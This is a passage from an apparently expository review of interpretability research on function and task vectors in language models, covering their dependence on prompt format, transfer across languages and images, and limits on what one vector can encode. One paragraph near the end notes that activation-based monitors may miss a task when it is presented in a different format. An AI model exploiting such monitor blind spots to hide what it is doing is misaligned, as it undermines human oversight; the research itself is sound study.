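compared with 55% in the original layout. The scores also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 16.7 percentage points instead of 1.7. So the vectors usually still work when the labels around the examples change, but part of their effect depends on those labels.

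The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues tried five, such as 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means'. GPT-J completed them with the antonym of x at most 2.7% of the time without the vector, and 46–68% of the time with it. The antonym vector can even override wording that points to a different task. With it, the model gave an antonym 53% of the time after one of the five prompts, "The word x can be understood as a synonym for".

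The scoring was lenient, because the antonym could appear anywhere in the next five tokens. Todd and colleagues also added the vector again at every token the model generated, which may explain some odd completions. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J translated "link" as "lien" and then continued in French. Todd and colleagues took this as a sign that the vector captures more than the translation of single words, but the model might also continue in French because each new injection pushes the next token towards French.

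The number of demonstrations seems to matter little once there are several. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) compares function vectors built from 4 to 10 demonstrations in Llama 2 7B. As the number grows, the cosine similarity between each vector and the next approaches 1. Nadaf likewise found no significant effect of template style in six models, though every template named its task. In all these tests, however, the model had to write the answer itself.

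### Choosing from a list

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson also varied the kind of answer. They studied seven relations between words, which they call concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translations, past tenses and plurals. They wrote 50 prompts per concept in each of three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English, where the model answers with the letter of one of four options. They tested Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

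They selected attention heads in two ways. The first was activation patching, which they used much as Todd and colleagues did, except that they averaged over all the formats. This finds heads that affect the answer, but it does not test whether a head's output stays the same when the format changes.

The other method, representational similarity analysis, tests that stability but not the effect on the answer. For each head, it takes four steps:

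1. Record the head's output at the last token of all 1,050 prompts.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts, about 550,000 pairs in all.
3. Mark each pair 1 if the two prompts share a concept and 0 if they don't, ignoring the format.
4. Calculate the rank correlation $\rho$ between the similarities and the marks.

In symbols, with $v_i$ for the output on prompt $i$ and $c_i$ for that prompt's concept,

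$$\text{score} = \rho\big(\cos(v_i, v_k),\ [c_i = c_k]\big)$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the concepts match and 0 otherwise. A head scores highly if its outputs for antonyms in English, in French and in multiple choice resemble one another more than they resemble its outputs for plurals. Adding up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors clustered by prompt format, while concept vectors clustered by concept. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Within format groups, the average similarity was 0.90 for function vectors and 0.55 for concept vectors, so concept vectors also retain some information about format.

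The difference between the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors seems to come from the list of options, or from having to choose among them. When Opiełka and colleagues changed the multiple-choice prompts so that the model wrote out the chosen word instead of a letter, the function vectors still grouped by format. The use of different heads for multiple choice does not seem to fully explain the difference either. Three heads in the 70B Llama were among the ten most important for every format, and even their outputs were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

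The two kinds of vector also share few heads. In all four models, their top-five lists had no heads in common, and their top-20 lists shared at most four. The separation is weaker further down the rankings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top-100 lists shared 28 heads, while two random sets of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about ten.

### Starting a task and strengthening one

To see how the two kinds of vector affect behaviour, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three examples of one concept followed by two translations from English to French. Without intervention, the models tend to translate the query. The researchers used a vector from one of the three formats to try to make the models apply the first concept instead.

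One of these prompts started with antonyms and ended with the query "salty". Without a vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the first piece of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The table lists the tokens whose probability rose by the most percentage points after an antonym vector was injected.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
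| Open-ended English | sweet +56, fresh +16, bland +6 | sweet +49, fresh +8, bland +3 |
| Open-ended French | su +31, dou +27, frais +5 | sweet +54, fresh +9, bland +3 |
| Multiple choice | ( +53, A +1, new line +1 | sweet +35, fresh +12, bland +4 |

The function vector from English prompts had the largest effect on "sweet". The one from French prompts promoted "su" and "dou", the likely beginnings of the French antonyms "sucré" and "doux". The one from multiple-choice prompts promoted an opening bracket, which could begin an answer such as "(d)" but is useless here. All three concept vectors promoted "sweet".

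Other concepts showed a similar pattern. Function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, but often lost them when the formats differed, especially when the vector came from multiple choice. Concept vectors had smaller effects that depended less on the source of the vector. The push towards French was substantial only in the two larger models. Function vectors from Spanish prompts produced it almost as strongly, so they seem to carry a general signal for "foreign language" rather than one for French in particular.

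Concept vectors are steady across formats partly because of how their heads were selected. Opiełka and colleagues chose heads that were stable across the same three formats that they then used in the steering test. A stronger test would use a format that was not used in the selection.

Concept vectors are also seriously limited because they worked only when the prompt already contained examples of the task. They had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts, and patching their heads into corrupted prompts did not restore the right answer. They seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already demonstrates, but they can't trigger one on their own. Function vectors can trigger a task without examples, but they also carry some information about the prompt format.

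A Spanish version of the test supports this interpretation. The prompts contained Spanish antonyms and ended with translations from Spanish to English. Concept vectors from English prompts pushed the model towards Spanish antonyms. The vector apparently strengthened the concept of antonyms, while the prompt determined the language.

Opiełka and colleagues suggest two ways the concept heads and the function-vector heads might be related. The concept heads may detect the task and the function-vector heads carry it out, much like the encoding and decoding stages that Han and colleagues describe. Alternatively, the concept heads may be part of a backup circuit that the model does not need while its main mechanism works. Both kinds of head occur in similar layers, which fits two parallel mechanisms somewhat better than a strict sequence.

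A later experiment gives some evidence against concept heads being purely a backup. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tested 17 models on abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. They disabled more and more heads, starting with those that ranked highest on each score. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. For concept heads, the largest extra loss was 20.7 points. If they were purely a backup, removing them should do little harm while the main circuit is intact.

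However, the loss from removing concept heads peaked only after 19.5% of all heads were gone. A set that large may well have included important function-vector heads, since the two rankings overlap lower down. The random heads also came from any layer, so part of the loss could reflect which layers the concept heads are in rather than what they do. Removing concept heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, as Yin and Steinhardt did with induction heads, would better separate the two hypotheses.

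### Instructions and demonstrations

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis, Lake and Williams built function vectors from written instructions for 50 simple tasks. They proceeded as follows:

1. They had Llama-3.1-405B write instructions for each task after seeing examples of it. For antonyms, one was "Reverse the semantic meaning".
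2. For each model they studied, they kept the five instructions that gave the highest accuracy and averaged every head's output over 100 prompts that the model answered correctly.
3. They replaced the instructions with uninformative text, scored the heads as Todd and colleagues did, and built the vector from the top 20.

The third step needed a new kind of corrupted prompt, because an instruction has no labels to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with three kinds of text: random tokens about as probable as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. An instruction for another task still signals that there is a task to do, so using it helps to find heads that carry information about which task. The other two replacements may also pick out heads that only signal the presence of a task. All three picked out broadly similar heads, and Davidson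 and colleagues averaged the results.

In the best models, the instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. They worked better in models with instruction tuning or similar further training than in base models. They did badly when the prompt contained ten examples with shuffled labels, where demonstration vectors did much better. Demonstration vectors also lost accuracy, though less than instruction vectors did, when the test prompt was of a different kind from the prompts used to find their attention heads.

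In each version of Llama 3.2 3B, 7 of the 20 heads selected with instructions were also among the 20 selected with demonstrations, compared with 4 in each version of Llama 3.1 8B. This overlap is larger than chance, which would give fewer than one shared head on average, but most of the heads differ. The shared heads' outputs for instructions and demonstrations were more alike in later layers than in earlier ones.

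Adding both vectors at once gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, except in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Davidson and colleagues took this as evidence that the two contain complementary information. But in some models, adding a single vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so part of the gain comes from making a larger addition. Doubling one vector worked less well when they chose the best layer for each intervention, and when they tested each vector on the kind of prompt it did not come from. The vectors probably do differ in useful ways, but it is unclear how much that contributes to the gain.

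Davidson and colleagues also report an asymmetry. They combined heads selected with instructions and outputs recorded on demonstrations, then tried the reverse. The first combination usually worked better. They concluded that inferring a task from instructions relies on heads that play a minor part with demonstrations, while the main demonstration heads are less useful for instructions. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the causal effects of the two sets of heads were:

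| Heads selected with | Effect in demonstration prompts | Effect in instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

The instruction heads had about twice as large an effect on demonstration prompts (0.0037) as the demonstration heads had on instruction prompts (0.0019). But the best heads for demonstrations also have larger effects in general. The instruction heads had 25% of the demonstration heads' effect on demonstration prompts, and the demonstration heads had 28% of the instruction heads' effect on instruction prompts. In the other three models with these figures, the percentages were 16–23% for the instruction heads and 33–50% for the demonstration heads. The asymmetry may therefore reflect stronger signals from demonstrations more than any difference in how widely the heads are useful.

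### Orthogonal vectors with the same effect

The results on layouts and on multiple choice are compatible. When the labels around the examples change, the model still only has to write the answer. Multiple choice also requires it to compare options and pick one, and the vector includes information about that. Instructions fall somewhere in between, because the model gives the same kind of answer but has to work out the task from different text.

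It is tempting to conclude that a model has unrelated codes for "antonym" in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Near-orthogonality does not require this. Suppose that each function vector is the sum of a format part with squared length 9 and a concept part with squared length 1, and that all the different parts are orthogonal. The cosine similarities are then

$$\text{same format, different concepts: } \frac{9}{9+1} = 0.90$$

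$$\text{same concept, different formats: } \frac{1}{9+1} = 0.10$$

The first figure equals the average that Opiełka and colleagues found within formats, and the second means the vectors are nearly orthogonal. Yet the concept part is identical in both formats by construction. They argue that cosine similarity should detect a shared concept, but here the shared concept would produce a similarity of only 0.10, which is easy to miss. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would give a better test.

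Some evidence suggests that format does have a common effect that one could subtract. *From Stories to Features* (2026) uses short stories to build a different kind of concept vector, a direction between a concept and its opposite. When the prompt format changed, the directions for 1,036 such pairs moved largely within the same ten dimensions. These accounted for 71–75% of the movement, compared with less than 1% if it had been spread evenly across all dimensions.

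The part of a hidden state that carries the task can also be small. Tang and colleagues corrupted prompts so that Llama-3-8B could no longer infer which relation they demonstrated. They then restored a subspace of 68–73 dimensions, out of 4,096, from the intact prompt. This recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none. Two hidden states can therefore be very different overall and still match in the few dimensions that carry the task.

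Vectors may have the same effect even if they have no part in common. If a later component responds to the direction $r = (1, 1)$, then the orthogonal vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ affect it equally, because both have a dot product of 1 with $r$. Nadaf cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all induced the same behaviour.

Steering vectors behave similarly. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built them from seven types of prompt and found that the vectors often pointed in different directions, though no type clearly worked best. In related experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors with similar average effects. The directions may differ because some prompts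 end just before the answer and others just after it. For every prompt type, the effects varied widely across inputs, so two vectors with similar average effects may still affect the same input differently.

Similarity is also a weak guide to transfer between different behaviours. Across 1,176 measurements in four models, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.29 between the cosine similarity of two steering vectors and the effect of one on the behaviour the other targets. The correlation falls to 0.04 if the signs of the similarity and the effect are ignored.

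In patching experiments, Opiełka and colleagues found that function-vector heads can help across formats even though their outputs in different formats are nearly orthogonal. They copied the outputs of single heads in Llama 3.1 70B from good prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another. The table gives the largest gain in the probability of the right answer.

| Copied from | Copied into | Largest gain |
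|---|---|---|
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 |
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

Head outputs from multiple-choice prompts helped with open-ended questions, but the reverse hardly helped. Open-ended prompts may leave out something the model needs to choose an option. Or a single head may not be able to do much for multiple choice, since the task has more steps. In either case, a head's output from a multiple-choice prompt evidently contains something about the concept that the model can use in another format.

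This also helps explain the bracket in the "salty" example. When researchers patch a single head, the rest of the corrupted prompt still shows the model what an answer looks like. But Opiełka and colleagues added a whole function vector to this model at ten times its normal strength, and at that strength the part of the vector that encodes format can override the format of the prompt. A vector can therefore carry usable information about a task and still produce the wrong kind of output.

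### One vector per task?

Opiełka and colleagues propose replacing the single vector $a_f$ for each task $f$ with a vector $a(f, \phi)$ that also depends on the prompt format $\phi$. This fits the evidence on function vectors better. Hendel and colleagues' formula, $f(x; A(S))$, can still hold for each format, but $A(S)$ then represents the task as the prompt presents it, so two sets of demonstrations for the same task can give quite different vectors.

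The dependence on format also makes it harder to tell from a model's internal activity which task it is doing. Davidson and colleagues point out that a monitor might detect a task when the prompt gives examples of it but miss the same task when the prompt describes it. A monitor that looked for a vector's full direction would be especially unreliable, because much of that direction may come from the format.

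A weaker version of the one-vector claim may still be true: the vectors for each format could share a small component that identifies the task. Concept vectors are a natural candidate, but they cannot start a task, which counts against them. To support the weaker claim, researchers would need to isolate a component from several formats and show that it induces the task in a format not used to find it, and that removing it from the model's activations impairs the task in every format.

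## Testing whether the vector survives a change of language or modality

Changing the language of a prompt replaces almost every word in it, and using pictures removes most of the words. A task vector that still works after such a change can't depend much on particular words. But it may carry only a broad signal, such as "answer in another language", while the prompt and the model supply the rest of the task.

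### Promoting translations in ten languages

In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) built function vectors in three small multilingual models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya. They built each vector from English words paired with their translations into one language (French, German or Spanish). They then added each vector to zero-shot prompts for 120 English words and looked up the correct translations in ten languages, including Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

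Their measure was the position of the correct translation's first token when all tokens are ordered by probability:

$$\Delta\text{rank} = \text{rank without the vector} - \text{rank with the vector}$$

All three vectors improved the correct token's average rank in the other languages too, mainly when added in the middle layers. Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese gained most, but their correct tokens started much lower and so had more room to rise.

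A gain in rank is much weaker evidence than a correct translation. Laiyk and colleagues point out that a token can rise from rank 10,000 to 5,000 and still be far from the top. One such jump can also inflate an average. If nine words stay at rank 3 and a tenth word makes that jump, the average gain is 500 places, although the model translates nothing correctly. Only one token can rank first, so a vector that promotes translations in ten languages at once can't produce the right answer in all ten.

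The tokens that gained the most probability are more informative. For "password" in Gemma, the Italian "parola" gained 11 percentage points, even though none of the vectors came from Italian prompts. The Spanish "contraseña" gained 3 and the Russian word less than 1. For "fridge", the English word "refrigerator" comes first in the list of top gains. So the vector seems to promote words with the same meaning, whatever their language, unlike the function vectors from French and Spanish prompts, which carry a general foreign-language signal.

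Laiyk and colleagues also found that the translation directions they compared shared 8 of their top 10 heads in Gemma, 7 in Llama and 6 in Tiny Aya. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems that the vectors are similar, because Todd and colleagues built function vectors for quite different tasks from one fixed set of heads. Comparing the vectors themselves would be a more direct test.

To test whether the models use the vector's direction, Laiyk and colleagues removed it from the hidden states:

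$$\tilde h = h - \alpha (h \cdot u)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the component of $h$ along $v$. Correct translations then fell in rank, including in languages not used to build the vector. Accuracy on eleven general benchmarks changed by at most two points, except for a three-point drop for Gemma on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The damage was therefore fairly specific to translation, but it was again measured by rank. A stronger test would count how many translations the model gets right when the prompt includes demonstrations.

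### Separating the meaning from the target language

Laiyk and colleagues' method for choosing heads probably favours a vector that only weakly encodes the target language. Their corrupted prompts shuffle the French words among the demonstrations, so every answer is still French. A head that encodes only "French" therefore adds little that the prompt lacks, and the method will tend to give it a low score.

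*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) used two kinds of corrupted prompt to separate these signals. Prompts with correct example translations in a mixture of languages pick out heads that carry the target language. Prompts that instead give unrelated sentences in the right language pick out heads that carry the match in meaning. In Gemma-3-12B, about 23% of the top 5% of heads on one score were also in the top 5% on the other (a Jaccard index of 0.13).

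They tested the vectors on whole sentences and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, and with a neural metric. When the prompt specified neither a task nor a language, adding the outputs of about 1% of heads from each group produced translations about as good as those from an explicit instruction. Adding outputs from only one group worked much less well.

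Next they combined the language vectors from one translation direction, such as English to French, with the meaning vectors from another. Translation quality stayed about the same, except when the meaning vectors came from directions involving Wolof, a language the model handles poorly. The meaning vectors had cosine similarities of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 across directions. The language vectors were similar mainly when the target languages were the same or closely related. Those for French decoded to words such as "French" and "Québec".

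The model wrote usable translations, which is better evidence for a shared translation component than a gain in rank. The result also shows that this component is only part of the task. The part that preserves meaning transfers between languages, but translation into French also needs a signal for French. Whether a target language needs such a signal depends on the model's defaults. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the language heads, Gemma still produced English when English was the target, but could no longer write consistently in other target languages.

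An earlier patching experiment supports the same division. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate "book" from German to Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the last token's hidden state from the first prompt to the second, one layer at a time. When they copied an early layer, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. Copying a layer from around 12 to 16 changed the answer to "lemon" in Italian, and copying a later layer changed it to "book" in Italian. In the middle layers, the hidden state already carried the output language but not yet the word to translate.

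### Detecting emotions in five languages

Classification is a cleaner test, because the task can stay the same while the language of the input changes. In August 2026, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues ran such a test in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The inputs were sentences in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, each of which could express several emotions, such as joy and surprise, or none. They built one function vector per language from prompts with five demonstrations, using attention heads they had selected on a simpler task.

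The table gives macro-F1 scores for Qwen3-8B. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the model predicts, and macro-F1 averages it over the emotions. The fourth column averages the scores for vectors from the four other languages.

| Language of the sentences | Zero-shot | Vector from the same language | Vectors from other languages | Five demonstrations |
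|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 52.1 | 66.6 |
| German | 16.9 | 41.9 | 42.8 | 64.1 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.8 | 61.4 | 71.6 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 74.5 | 71.6 | 73.9 |

The source language hardly matters. Vectors from other languages did slightly better than the German vector on German, and elsewhere they scored at most three points below the same-language vector. In Llama, the Russian vector scored 43.0 on English sentences, compared with 39.6 for the English vector and a baseline of 36.1. The vectors usually recover only part of the gain from five demonstrations. This comparison is rough because Xue and colleagues scored one generated token in the zero-shot tests and up to ten in the few-shot tests.

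They also added the vectors to prompts that already had demonstrations. When the demonstrations and the sentence were in the same language, Qwen's score rose in four of five cases, and the average gain across all five was 1.5 points. When the languages differed, it rose in 17 of 20 cases, by an average of 2.9 points. The largest gain was for German sentences after English demonstrations, from 45.2 to 59.1.

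However, only the sentence in the German zero-shot prompts is in German, while the instructions and the list of emotions are in English. A vector could therefore transfer even if it encoded little more than "answer now, with one of these emotion words" and left the model to determine which emotion fits. The shared wording may also help explain why the Qwen vectors had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 across languages.

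A second test fits this explanation. Xue and colleagues removed the instruction and put lists of colours and countries before the list of emotions. Without a vector, Qwen scored 0.6 on English sentences and sometimes answered with a colour. Vectors from the five languages raised the score to between 45 and 50. Pointing the model back to the list of emotions would account for much of the gain.

Xue and colleagues report no control with a random vector or a vector from another task. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, show why the random-vector control matters. They computed a vector for each language by averaging the difference between hidden states for parallel texts in that language and in English, then used it to help models answer questions in that language after English demonstrations. On mathematics problems in twelve languages, these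 vectors raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 61.0% to 65.9%, a gain of 4.9 points. Random vectors of the same length, tuned in the same way, raised it to 62.4%, a gain of 1.4 points.

A random vector is unlikely to produce gains of 20 points or more in emotion detection. A vector from another labelling task might produce much of these gains if it mainly makes the model choose from a list. A vector from a task with the same labels, such as naming the emotion a sentence is meant to cause in the reader, would test this.

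### From text examples to pictures

Many vision-language models consist of a language model and an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors that the language model processes alongside those for words. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested whether a vector taken from text could make such a model do the same task on a picture. They copied a single hidden state, as Hendel and colleagues did, from the last colon before an answer in a prompt with five text examples, such as "Greece" with the answer "Athens". They put it at the matching colon and layer in a run with only a picture, such as a country's flag, and scored the first token the model generated.

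Luo and colleagues used six tasks: a country's capital and currency, an animal's Latin name and the word for its young, and a food's colour and flavour. They chose one layer per model using 30 validation examples for each task and tested on 100 others. LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 build on existing language models, while Mantis-Fuyu comes from a model trained from scratch on text and images together.

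| Average accuracy on pictures | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Text examples in the prompt | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Image examples in the prompt | – | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Vector from image examples | – | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Vector from text examples | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

LLaVA has no image-example scores because it can't learn from image examples in its prompt. Always giving the most common answer among the examples would score 0.14.

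The text vector did far better than the text examples it came from. In Idefics2, the recovery fraction is nearly 300%, but mostly because the denominator is so small. With text examples followed by a picture, the models often described the picture or repeated the input instead of doing the task. The vector avoids this failure, but that doesn't mean it holds more information than the examples. The gap was also much smaller on three tasks from a visual question-answering dataset, where Luo and colleagues used long text descriptions in place of pictures. Text examples in the prompt scored 0.63 there, and the vector scored 0.69.

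Image examples are a fairer comparison, and Idefics2's text vector beat them by eight points on average. That advantage comes from one task, words for young animals, on which the vector scored 0.62 and the image examples 0.12. Without that task, the vector averages 0.48 and the image examples 0.49. Some of the other models' scores are also less impressive when broken down by task. LLaVA's text vector scored 0.18 on young animals and 0.31 on flavours, exactly what a model would score by always giving the most common answer.

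A comparison of all four combinations gives the best evidence that text and images lead to similar vectors:

| Vector from | Query | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Text | Image | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Image | Text | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Image | Image | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Text vectors worked better than image vectors on both text and image queries, and both kinds of vector worked better on text queries. If each modality had its own code for the task, vectors should work best on queries in their own modality. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples give noisier vectors because the model must first recognise what each image shows. Image queries require the same step. If we allow for the noisier image vectors and the harder image queries, transferring a vector between modalities seems to reduce performance only slightly.

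The vectors also carry more than the type of input. The tasks come in pairs that share an input type, so a vector that encoded only "country" could not determine whether the model gives a capital or a currency. In Idefics2, the vectors for these two tasks decoded to words such as "cities" and "currency", whether they came from text or images. But the answers are words in both modalities, and the model already has the facts it needs to produce them. The shared content could therefore be as simple as "name the city that goes with this", as the trigger account would predict.

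Similar vectors can come from different heads and neurons. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the components that three vision-language models use for text and image versions of five tasks, such as counting objects. On average, the two versions shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was almost zero where the models processed the text or picture itself, and 38% at the last token, where they produced the answer. But the components for one modality could stand in for those of the other at the last token and at the tokens of the question, though not at the tokens of the text or picture. Luo and colleagues took their vectors from a position just before the answer, where the two modalities are most likely to agree.

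### Vectors from instructions alone

Luo and colleagues also took vectors from instructions with no examples, such as "The capital city of the country:", and injected them into Idefics2 when it was given pictures. When they ignored capitalization, a vector from one instruction did about as well as a vector from five text examples. Averaging the two vectors improved on the example vector alone by 18%. They suggest that the instruction gives a general definition of the task, while the examples show what form the answer should take.

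An instruction vector can also override a question already in the prompt. Luo and colleagues asked Idefics2 one question about a picture and injected the vector for a different one. GPT-4o rated 36% of the responses as attempts at the injected task, compared with 9% when the new instruction was in the system prompt instead. For creative tasks, such as inventing a book title, the figures were 65% and 6%. An attempt counted whether or not the answer was correct, so these results are evidence that the vector can select a task but don't measure how well the model does it.

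Luo and colleagues describe the shared vector as invariant to both modality and format, but the evidence for format is weaker than this suggests. Instructions and examples both led to short, freely written answers, and none of these tests used multiple choice, where function vectors change most. A gain from averaging the two vectors also suggests that they differ in useful ways, or at least in their noise.

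### From a language model to the vision-language model built on it

Luo and colleagues gave the same text examples to two language models, Vicuna and Mistral, and to the vision-language models built from them, LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2. Vectors for the same task had a cosine similarity of 0.95 between Vicuna and LLaVA-v1.5 and 0.89 between Mistral and Idefics2. Vectors for different tasks had an average similarity of 0.58, so a large part of every vector is unrelated to the particular task.

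One can estimate how well the task-specific part survived. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part common to all tasks and an orthogonal part for its own task, and that training on images left the common part unchanged. If the task parts for different tasks are unrelated, the common part accounts for 0.58 of the squared length. The similarity $\rho$ between the two models' task parts then satisfies

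$$0.95 = 0.58 + 0.42\,\rho$$

This gives $\rho \approx 0.88$ for LLaVA, and the same calculation gives 0.74 for Idefics2. The task parts would still be closely related, but less so than the raw similarities suggest.

Luo and colleagues then injected the language models' vectors into the vision-language models for picture queries. LLaVA's average accuracy was 0.37 with Vicuna's vectors and 0.32 with its own. Idefics2's was 0.52 with Mistral's vectors and 0.51 with its own. LLaVA's improvement came almost entirely from young animals and flavours, the two tasks where its own vectors did no better than always giving the most common answer. Neither Vicuna nor Mistral processes images, so text alone was enough to produce a vector that works on pictures.

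A broader kind of vector has a smaller effect. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) describes vectors taken from language models working on text-only problems. Injecting them raised average scores on three multimodal benchmarks from 66.6 to 68.3 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 67.8 to 69.0 for InternVL2.5. The vectors for visual mathematics came from written school problems, so they can't specify how to read a particular chart or diagram. They may mainly encourage a way of working that suits both written and visual problems.

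Vectors transfer most easily between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. Fine-tuning changes the original weights $W$ to $W + \Delta W$ but keeps the same layers and number of coordinates. If $\Delta W$ is small, a direction that represented "capital city" at layer 18 will still represent roughly the same thing. Luo and colleagues could therefore copy the vector directly, without the alignment map that separately trained models need.

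## Finding the tasks that one vector cannot carry

A model can recognise most of the tasks so far from an example or two and already knows how to do them. Task vectors do much worse on some others, such as sorting strings by length or marking which words a "not" applies to. Either one vector can't hold what these tasks require, or the usual methods build the vector badly. Only the first explanation would limit what a task vector could ever encode.

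### Why a vector may act like one demonstration

Dong and colleagues derived a limit for linear transformers, simplified models whose attention skips the usual exponential weighting. These models learn to predict $y = Wx$ from demonstrations, where $x$ and $y$ are lists of numbers and the matrix $W$ changes with every prompt. Each demonstration takes up three tokens: the input, an arrow and the output. Dong and colleagues proved that training can settle on the following solution, and the weights of the models they trained closely matched it:

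1. The first layer joins each input $x_i$ to its output $y_i$.
2. The same layer fills each arrow with a weighted sum of the demonstrations. Apart from constants, the arrow then holds $\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and $\bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$.
3. Later layers estimate $W$ by gradient descent. After a single step, the estimate is proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$.

The task vector is the hidden state at the last arrow. In a prompt with only a query, the later layers treat it as a single demonstration with input $\bar x$ and output $\bar y$, so their estimate becomes

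$$W' = \bar y\, \bar x^\top, \qquad W'x = (\bar x \cdot x)\, \bar y$$

This matrix has rank one, so its output for any query is a multiple of $\bar y$. When the prompt includes the demonstrations, the estimate is a sum of several such matrices and can have a higher rank.

A two-letter alphabet shows what goes wrong. Let $a = (1, 0)$ and $A = (0, 1)$, and let the task be to swap the case, with the demonstrations a → A and A → a. From the separate demonstrations, the model gets

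$$A a^\top + a A^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns each letter into the other. If the arrow adds the demonstrations with equal weights, $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are both $(1, 1)$, and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output is then $(1, 1)$ for either query, so the two letters tie. With weights of 2 and 1, it is $(2, 4)$ for a and $(1, 2)$ for A, so the answer is A both times. The sum preserves the letters but not the pairing of inputs with outputs. A negative weight would work for this one pair but not for a longer alphabet, because the largest entry in a multiple of $\bar y$ can fall on at most two letters, one for positive multiples and one for negative.

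These sums do not improve the linear models' predictions when all the demonstrations are available, but they help when training randomly deletes tokens, because they retain information from the lost demonstrations. Dong and colleagues suggest that other disturbances, such as normalisation, play a similar role to token deletion in large language models.

### Tasks that run in both directions

Dong and colleagues tested the limit in a real model by combining familiar tasks with their inverses. The mixed-case letters described earlier are one example, and the table gives others. In each mixed task, the right answer depends on what kind of word the query is.

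| Task (Llama-7B) | Vector, one way | Vector, the other way | Demonstrations, mixed | Vector, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| English and Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Present and "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present and past | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |
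| Copying letters | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The "-ing" task is the clearest failure of these. The vector works almost perfectly in either direction alone, but it gets only half as many mixed queries right as the demonstrations do. Other rows are weaker evidence. On mixed present and past tenses, for example, the model scored only 0.52 even with demonstrations, so it had hardly learned the task the vector was supposed to encode.

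Copying and antonyms are the two exceptions, and the theory allows for both. A rank-one matrix can turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Both vectors must be multiples of $\bar y$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$, and applying the matrix twice gives $c^2 = 1$. Copying is the case $y = x$. Dong and colleagues match antonyms to $y = -x$. This is less convincing because "big" and "small" have a lot in common, so their vectors are unlikely to be exact opposites.

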